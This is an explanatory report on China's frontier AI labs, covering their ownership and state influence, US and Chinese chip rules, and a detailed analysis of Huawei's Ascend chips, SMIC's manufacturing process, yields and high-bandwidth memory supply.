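# China's AI labs: Huawei's chips, research talent and state control

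## The labs, their chips and the meaning of autonomy

China's frontier AI labs are companies that train general-purpose AI models close to the best in the world. The main ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance's Seed division. Training such models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. The leading Chinese substitute is Ascend, a line of AI chips from the telecoms and electronics company Huawei. The labs also compete for a limited number of top researchers, and the government both promotes AI and regulates it closely.

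### The labs and their owners

Four of the six labs are start-ups and two belong to large internet companies. State-backed institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also build large models, but companies produce the strongest Chinese ones.

| Lab | Kind | Base | Main models | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up | Hangzhou | V and R series | Private, preparing to list |
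| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Beijing | Kimi | Private, has filed to list in Hong Kong |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Start-up | Beijing | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Shanghai | MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Qwen | Team within Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen | Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong |
| Seed | Division of ByteDance | Beijing | Doubao | ByteDance is private |

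DeepSeek's ownership is the most concentrated. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June 2026 to 67.4% in November, according to registry filings reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The new stake is just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires to change a company's articles or capital.

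DeepSeek's outside investors received few rights for their money. The company raised about 51 billion yuan in its first round, in June 2026, including some 20 billion from Liang. *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, in The Standard, cites The Information as reporting that most investors had to put their money in a partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which is government-backed, was the exception. It invested directly and kept its voting rights. It put in around $150 million, having at one point planned to lead the round, according to people quoted in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. At the reported valuation of about 330 billion yuan, that bought roughly 0.3% of the company.

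The second round raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that its 31 investors hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through another partnership, again without votes. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each have about 9.6% of that partnership, or some 1.65% of DeepSeek. China Mobile, a state-owned phone operator, has slightly less. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the round, which would come to a little under 5% of the company. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* also lists as shareholders SMIC and CXMT, the Chinese manufacturers of computing chips and memory on which Huawei depends. The state therefore has a good deal of money in DeepSeek, but nearly all of it carries no votes. Its one voting stake is far too small to outvote Liang, so if officials direct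 the company, they do so by means other than shareholder votes.

Moonshot's backers are more conventional. They include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital, HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and, since May 2026, Meituan and China Mobile, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

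Of the labs, Z.ai has the oldest ties to public institutions. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a state university, founded it in 2019, and Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds back it, as reported in The Straits Times' *China's OpenAI rival Zhipu rises after $715 million IPO*. That backing helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises, so the state is both a part-owner and a customer.

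MiniMax looks quite different on paper. It is a Cayman Islands company whose investors include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Straits Times' *China AI firm MiniMax jumps 54% in Hong Kong debut*. 东方财富网's *MiniMax解禁在即 阿里、米哈游两大战略股东表示长期看好* (2026) lists Alibaba and the games studio miHoYo as its two largest investors. The company has two classes of shares with unequal voting rights. The new ordinary shares it placed in July 2026 equalled 11.35% of its existing capital but only 3.41% of the votes on most matters, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026). This implies that the other class holds at least 70% of those votes.

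Alibaba has no controlling shareholder, and a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of its board. It runs Qwen and also owns part of three competitors, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and created TikTok, does not publish a full list of shareholders. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutions owned about 60% of ByteDance, its founder 20% and its employees 20%. Those institutions include the American firms General Atlantic, KKR and Susquehanna, and the head of General Atlantic sits on ByteDance's board, according to Income Magazine's *ByteDance, evaluată la 550 de miliarde de dolari, în creştere puternică*.

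### What an AI chip does

Labs use chips to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. During training, the chips process a vast body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's parameters again at every step, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

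"Chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. Manufacturers cannot make a computing die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so designers often place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them and consists of stacked memory dies, with very dense wiring connecting each stack to a computing die. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large computing dies to eight stacks of HBM.

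Memory has a capacity, measured in gigabytes, and a bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. Huawei lists the 950DT, a version of its newest Ascend chip, at 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second. At that bandwidth, the chip needs 36 milliseconds to read its full memory once, however fast it calculates. Operators can reduce the effect of this limit by serving many users with each pass, but they cannot remove it.

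Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but it speeds up arithmetic and saves memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In FP16 they would take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 39 of the Huawei chips just described. In FP4 they would fit on ten. Training generally needs more precision than inference, although labs now do part of their training in FP8.

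One chip therefore has several top speeds, one for each number format, and comparing speeds across formats is misleading. A TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and a PFLOPS is a thousand trillion. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, peaks at 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4. Comparing its FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed would make the chips look equally fast, but in FP8 the H100 is about twice as fast.

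### Two measures of computing power

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

The research group Epoch AI uses FP8 speeds for this, except for the older Ascend 910C, which it compares with the H100 in FP16 because the 910C cannot calculate natively in FP8. On this measure, 10,000 Ascend 950s are equivalent to about 5,100 H100s. The figure is based only on paper specifications and leaves out memory, the links between chips, the type of work and software quality. Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to be lower, mainly because CANN, the software layer for programming Ascend chips, is less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's counterpart.

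Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) captures part of what is missing. It is the share of the theoretical speed that a training run puts to use:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

"Useful" work includes only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. Training a standard model requires about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Work that the chips repeat after a crash or to save memory does not count. A lab training in FP16 on 1,000 H100s has a combined peak of 989 PFLOPS. If the run achieves 400 PFLOPS of useful work, its MFU is about 40%. At an MFU of 20%, the lab would need twice as many chips to finish in the same time, so a lab with many chips may still do only a modest amount of useful computing.

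### Who makes the rules

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in 2023 it moved to stop Chinese companies ordering them through affiliates abroad. Many then rented computing power in foreign data centres, above all in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but by Epoch AI's count Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Restrictions on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, keep SMIC from making chips as dense as those of Taiwan's TSMC. US policy on Nvidia's less advanced chips has changed repeatedly. In 2025 the government halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, then let them resume, and in December it agreed to sales of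 the stronger H200. In November 2026 it required data centres to obtain a licence before renting computing power above a set threshold to Chinese clients.

On the Chinese side, four bodies matter most:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and oversees the checks that AI services face before they open to the public.
- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, including those on technology, and many of the rules on cross-border investment.
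- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the chip, telecoms and software industries and sets technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, draws up economic plans, guides large projects such as data centres and houses the office that screens foreign investment for security risks.

Labs that want to sell shares must also go through the securities regulator. Z.ai must register with it before listing in Shanghai, and even MiniMax, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong, has to file its share placements with the regulator.

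### Six decisions

Whether China's labs are "independent" is too broad a question to answer. A lab's autonomy is better understood as the extent to which it makes six decisions for itself:

- Research agenda: which models to build and which problems to work on.
- People: whom to employ, and whether they may travel or take jobs abroad.
- Chips: which ones to buy or rent, and where to run them.
- Release: whether and when to offer a model to the public, and whether to let anyone download it.
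- Foreign sales: in which countries to do business, and with whom.
- Ownership: who may hold shares, and where the company is incorporated and listed.

A lab can have autonomy in one area and lack it in another because different people can block its decisions in each. Liang decides DeepSeek's research agenda, and he has promised investors that the company will keep pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or beat human thinking) and open-source technology. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that the company separates investment from voting rights to protect independent research. But shareholder arrangements cannot get DeepSeek Nvidia chips that the US government refuses to license.

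Moonshot published Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. In September 2026 it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model for a share of the revenue. It had less say over its ownership. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot had to dissolve its offshore holding structure and become a mainland company to win approval for its listing. Its foreign sales depend partly on the United States, where the Treasury secretary has said he might put the company on a trade blacklist.

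The Chinese state, the US government, investors and suppliers all limit a lab, so evidence that a lab is constrained does not by itself show that Beijing is responsible. The six decisions also affect one another. For example, freedom to choose a research agenda is of little use to a lab that lacks the chips to pursue it.

### What the evidence can show

Much of what outsiders know about the labs and their chips comes from company specifications, outside estimates and anonymous reporting. Specifications show what a chip should do at its best and allow comparisons between makers, but they don't show how fast it runs in a real data centre or how many of the chips work. A roadmap for chips not yet built shows only what the company intends. Specifications also need careful reading. For example, Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second for the Ascend 950's links, but Epoch AI takes this to be the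 sum of both directions and halves it before comparing it with Nvidia's figure.

Outside models and counts cover things that companies don't disclose, such as how many chips Huawei makes. Each rests on a chain of assumptions, so they are useful for orders of magnitude but not for exact figures. To estimate how much HBM smugglers bring into China, for instance, Epoch AI took unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% of the result to Huawei. It calls the estimate highly speculative. Studies that define a top-tier researcher as an author of a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, can trace where these people studied and work, but they miss anyone whose employer no longer lets them publish.

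Anonymous reporting is often the only source for what officials tell companies in private. Readers cannot check it, and the sources may have an interest in the story. Public records sometimes confirm it later. When The Information described DeepSeek's unusual share structure in June 2026, Reuters could not verify the report. By November the company register showed that one firm, 99% owned by Liang, manages the partnerships of both funding rounds. The register supports the report on who controls the partnerships, but its claim of a five-year lock-up still relies on unnamed sources.

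## How powerful a single Huawei chip is

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei designed two versions with the same computing dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and came out in early 2026. The 950DT is for decode and training, and Huawei scheduled it for the fourth quarter. Their predecessor, the 910C, dates from early 2025.

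| Chip | Launch | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | No native FP8 | No native FP4 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | No native FP4 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 279 | 8 |
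| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19–22 |

These are all theoretical peak figures. Huawei's come from the company's roadmap, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are about twice as high but apply only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the B300 at 10 PFLOPS in FP8, which appears to be a sparse figure, equivalent to about 5 PFLOPS in ordinary arithmetic. It also lists Rubin at 50 PFLOPS in FP4, but that figure applies only to inference, and the training figure is 35 PFLOPS.

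### Why the 950 trails Nvidia's chips

The 950 is only half as fast as the H100 in FP8, even though its two computing dies, at about 400 square millimetres each, are together about as large as the H100's single die. Transistor density explains a little of the difference, because the TSMC 5 nm-generation process used for the H100 fits roughly a fifth more transistors into the same area than SMIC's best. Most of the difference must therefore come from the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power supply. Huawei also used some of the 950's area for circuits that let it run programs in the style of Nvidia's CUDA, which makes the chip easier to program but leaves less room for arithmetic.

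Memory bandwidth depends mainly on the number of memory stacks and the speed of their connections, so a company with slower computing dies can still put fast memory next to them. The 950DT has four stacks of high-bandwidth memory and slightly more bandwidth than the H100. It could therefore come close to the H100 in decode, but would take about twice as long on work limited by arithmetic. The 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the older 910C, probably because it uses cheaper memory similar to that in phones. Epoch AI compares it to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same FP4 speed and bandwidth.

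The gap with the B300 is much larger, at 6.75 times in FP4 (13.5 ÷ 2). Nvidia's chip has two computing dies of nearly the maximum size, with about twice the 950's total area, and its process is again about a fifth denser. Together these account for a factor of roughly 2.4, and the remaining factor of 2.8 comes from design, clock speed and power. One design difference visible in the specifications is that going from FP8 to FP4 doubles the Ascend's speed but nearly triples the B300's, so the gap at FP8 is only about five times. The gap with Rubin is 17.5 times in both formats.

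These gaps are smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, although Huawei has not published a price. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT may therefore be better value than its arithmetic speed suggests for a lab that mainly serves finished models.

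### Printing fine circuits with older machines

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet machines, which use 193 nm light. In a single exposure, these can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, but the densest layers of a modern chip need spacings of 40 nm or less.

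SMIC gets lines this close together by patterning the same layer several times. It prints a row of lines, coats both sides of each one with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where there was one line, which halves the spacing. Repeating the procedure reduces it to a quarter. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of a Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends with a grid of 32 nm. The lowest layer of wiring, at 32.5 nm, also appears to need the procedure twice. Each extra step costs money and has to line up precisely with the earlier ones, which adds chances for error.

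With these methods, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's older N6 process, which does use EUV, fits slightly fewer, at 107.7 million. N+3 also has finer wires in its lowest layer than Intel's newest laptop chips, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked, because a process also depends on its other layers. TSMC makes Rubin on N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors into the same area, twice as many as N+3.

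SMIC can still improve without EUV, but each step is harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 137.8 million, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. A further step, N+5, could reach 163.6 million, but SMIC would probably have to move some of the wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC is advancing as well, with a 1.6 nm-class process planned by 2028, so Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold lead through 2030. (Names such as "5 nm" and "1.6 nm" denote a generation of technology and no longer match any length on the chip.)

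Density is also a poor guide to energy use. In tests that Ahmad and Wagner compiled, one of Apple's low-power phone cores did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's better core design accounts for part of this gap, so the comparison overstates the effect of the manufacturing process. Still, cooling limits how much power an AI chip can draw, and a less efficient process gives it less computing per watt.

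### What the teardowns establish

Outsiders know SMIC's process mainly from phone chips that specialist firms have bought and taken apart. In December 2025 one of these firms, TechInsights, identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. TechInsights also judged N+3 substantially less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, made by a different laboratory six months later, also place N+3 in the 7 nm class.

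N+3's existence and approximate density are therefore well established. Whether the Ascend 950 uses it is less certain, because these teardowns examined a phone chip. Teardowns also cannot show what share of a factory's dies work, because a chip sold in a phone has already passed the factory's tests.

TechInsights (2025) released its first analyses of the 910C to subscribers, and the findings became public through press reports. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that TSMC made the chip's computing dies and that Samsung and SK Hynix made its memory. The aggregator Particle.news adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older type, and that both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the export controls of 2020. SMIC also produces dies for the 910C, so these results may not apply to every unit. But the 910C's specifications are poor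 evidence of what China can make on its own, and the 950 will be a better test.

### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

Epoch AI estimates that each of the 910C's two computing dies measures about 665 square millimetres. Huawei reduced this to about 400 for the 950, although a larger die would have been faster. The likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. In a simple model, defects fall on a wafer at random and a single one ruins a die:

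Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so Epoch AI assumes that 70% of these dies work. That gives a D of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The middle column below uses the same defect density for larger dies, and the outer columns start from a lower and a higher phone-chip yield.

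| Die | Area (mm²) | If phone chip yields 50% | If phone chip yields 70% | If phone chip yields 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| One die of the 950 | 400 | 13% | 35% | 62% |
| One die of the 910C | 665 | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| Die near maximum size | 800 | 2% | 12% | 39% |

Huawei gave up 40% of the silicon in each chip, and in return it could get 3.3 times as many chips from the same wafers. At a yield of 18%, SMIC would have to process about 7,500 mm² of wafer for every working pair of 665 mm² dies. A working pair of 400 mm² dies would take about 2,270 mm². Splitting the silicon into two dies also helps, because the factory can test each die first and pair only those that work. A single 800 mm² die has the same area as the 950's pair but would use about 6,400 mm² of wafer, because one defect would spoil all of it.

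Real yields are probably higher than the formula's estimates because an AI chip consists largely of identical cores, and manufacturers can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the chip. Even so, large dies have lower yields than small ones, which matters more for the 950 than it did for the 910C because Huawei can no longer rely on dies from TSMC.

### The roadmap after September 2026

Huawei revised its plans at Huawei Connect, its annual conference, on 17 September 2026. Rotating chairman David Wang said the company would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, as reported in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 is to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

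| Chip | Earlier date | Revised date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

Huawei calls the 980's figures preliminary. The 960DT is now due about nine months earlier than planned, but Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* points out that the 2025 roadmap gave a single date for the whole 960 series. The 960PR is due only one quarter before that date.

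Huawei has also changed the specifications. Under the original plan, recorded in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the 960 would reach 4 PFLOPS in FP4 and the 970 would reach 8. Huawei now plans 8 for the 960PR and 14 for the 970, but it has lowered the 970's FP8 target from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei substantially reworked the circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which would help inference more than training.

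Epoch AI's report uses Huawei's earlier plan, so several of its forecasts are out of date. It expected no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024, until the 970 in late 2028. Under the new plan, the 960PR would match the 970's FP4 speed about five quarters sooner. Epoch AI also expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, based on a comparison of Rubin with the 950. At FP4, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR. At FP8, it would be about nine times as fast as either version.

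These are plans for chips that Huawei has yet to ship. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3 and the 970 on N+4, which is only about 20% denser. The 970 is supposed to be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 in FP8, so the remaining factor of three must come from larger dies, more dies per package and better circuits. Larger dies lower yields. Putting more dies in a package makes each failure more expensive, because one bad connection can waste several good dies and their memory. Nvidia is also putting more dies in each package, but with better tools. TSMC's packages can hold the equivalent of 5.5 maximum-size dies in 2026, and TSMC plans to reach 14 in 2028.

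### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term approach is to stack circuits vertically. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining tiny copper pads directly. AMD already sells processors with memory stacked on or under the computing die, but LogicFolding divides the logic itself. A signal that would have crossed the die on a long wire can instead take a short vertical path to the other layer, which saves time and requires fewer amplifiers. The two layers can fit twice as many transistors in the same area without making them smaller.

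The first results come from phones. In September 2026 Huawei launched the Mate XT 2 with the Kirin 9050 Pro, a processor with two layers of logic. Huawei says overall device performance is 42% better than in the previous model, according to TechNode (2026). TrendForce (2026) gives gains of 24% in single-core performance and 52% in multi-core performance. The previous phone used the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2, a less dense process than N+3. Folding may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

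Huawei also compared a folded chip, which it calls the Kirin 2026, with the more recent Kirin 9030 Pro. It reports that the folded chip has a 54% higher density, a 13% higher peak clock speed and a core that uses 41% less power at the same performance. As Epoch AI notes, the gains in clock speed and power apply to different settings. For the power test, Huawei slowed the core from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz and lowered its voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Power rises roughly with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so those changes alone would cut power use by about 39%. Folding helps by letting the core run at the lower speed and voltage without losing performance, but the phone cannot have the full power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time.

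A Huawei paper described by TrendForce (2026) reports that power density fell 73% in the phone's AI unit, even though stacking could make a chip run hotter by putting twice as many transistors in the same area. The unit still performs 29 trillion operations per second at a 63% lower clock speed, so it must do about 2.7 times as many operations in each clock cycle. This suggests that Huawei used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel at a slower pace. An AI chip designed for maximum speed would have less room to lower its clock speed in this way.

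Large AI dies are also much harder to stack. Both layers have to work, so if a factory bonds whole wafers without first selecting good dies, the share of working stacks is the square of the die yield. At the assumed phone-chip yield of 70%, about half of the stacks would work. For 800 mm² dies, only 1% to 2% would, before counting bonding failures. The inner surfaces of a stack are difficult to cool, and an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Warping, alignment and power delivery also get harder as dies grow. Even in the phone chip, Huawei folds only the most critical parts.

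Epoch AI therefore expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030, after Huawei has practised on several generations of phone chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* says the 970 and 980 will have a new "Tao architecture". Huawei uses that name broadly for shortening the time that data spends moving and being processed, and the architecture need not involve stacked logic.

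Huawei has some advantages here. Chinese firms have long experience in packaging, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in this way, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. But Huawei's target of matching the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 relies on counting the transistors in all layers and dividing by the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner put the target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre on a standardised measure. Counted in the same way, AMD's MI450X could reach about 460 million in 2026. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process.

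### How many years behind Huawei is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will keep doing so until at least 2030. One way to test this is to match each planned Ascend chip with the first comparable Nvidia chip.

| Measure | Ascend chip | Comparable Nvidia chip | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 960DT, early 2027: 2 PFLOPS | H100, 2022: 1.98 PFLOPS | More than four years |
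| FP4 speed | 960PR, third quarter of 2027: 8 PFLOPS | B200, late 2024: slightly faster | Nearly three years |
| FP4 speed | 970, 2028: 14 PFLOPS | B300, 2025: 13.5 PFLOPS | About three years |
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT, late 2026: 4 TB/s | H100, 2022: 3.35 TB/s | About four years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, early 2027: 9.6 TB/s | B200, late 2024: 8 TB/s | Just over two years |

The estimate is reasonably accurate as an average, but the lag depends on the work. It is longest in FP8, the most important format for training, where Huawei needs until 2027 to match the H100. The lag is about three years in FP4, and in memory bandwidth it could fall to about two if Huawei gets the fast memory it is counting on. The 970 would be the first Huawei chip to combine high FP4 speed with high bandwidth. The 960PR has less bandwidth than an H100, and the 960DT has the bandwidth but only half the 960PR's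 FP4 speed.

The revised roadmap makes the lower end of Epoch AI's range more plausible for inference than it was before September. For training, the evidence still favours four years or more. The 980, due in 2029, would reach 7.2 PFLOPS in FP8, less than half the speed Nvidia lists for Rubin in 2026.

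## How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei could get enough computing dies to make more chips, but it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US controls keep foreign manufacturers from selling HBM to China, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to produce it.

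### Where the computing dies come from

SMIC prints computing dies on silicon wafers, and a memory maker produces the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company mounts both on an interposer, a base with dense wiring, and then tests the finished chip. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips Huawei can make.

Until recently Huawei relied heavily on dies from TSMC. In 2024 it got around US controls by buying roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. The older Ascend 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so the chips in the study's count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. TSMC's dies could have covered all of that production, although SMIC also made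 some dies. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026.

SMIC therefore has to make the dies for the 950, but this takes only a modest part of its capacity. Suppose that 35% of the dies work, as Epoch AI's assumption about phone chips implies, and that packaging ruins one chip in five. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s would then take about 3,600 wafers a month. If only 13% of the dies work, it would take about 9,500. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a planned fivefold increase to 100,000, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Even 20,000 would be enough, but SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on these lines, and only some of the lines run the N+3 process that the 950 needs.

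Huawei is also building its own factories. By SemiAnalysis's count, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But more dies won't produce more AI chips unless Huawei can also get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated that China's logic factories could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for 300,000 at most.

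### The HBM stockpile

Each 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China, but companies had until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They put the whole stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Of those stacks, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung.

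Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, and that 80% of packaged chips work. A chip that fails takes its memory with it, so Huawei uses more memory than its finished chips contain:

Received: 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166.4 million GB

Used: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6 million GB

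Left: 44.8 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 more 910Cs

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to its own figure because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in some of the chips made in 2025, which saved part of the stockpile for 2026. That gives 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use up the stockpile. The old stacks cannot go into the 950DT, which needs faster memory with at least 24 GB per stack.

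### CXMT's attempt to replace imports

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory), has plenty of money and factory space. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, after a loss of 5.3 billion a year earlier. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Two more are under construction and another is in funding talks, which could raise total capacity above 600,000 wafers a month.

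HBM is much harder to make than ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer has to run thousands of vertical connections through each die, thin the dies, and stack eight or twelve of them without damaging them. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei and samples of the newer HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E reportedly works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of 2026 and to finish a packaging plant in Shanghai around then. In November, Tom's Hardware still judged that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume.

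CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. Its main business had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026, so every wafer it switches to low-yield HBM is one it could have used to make profitable ordinary memory. The government might still want it to switch, but CXMT's listing prospectus includes no HBM project.

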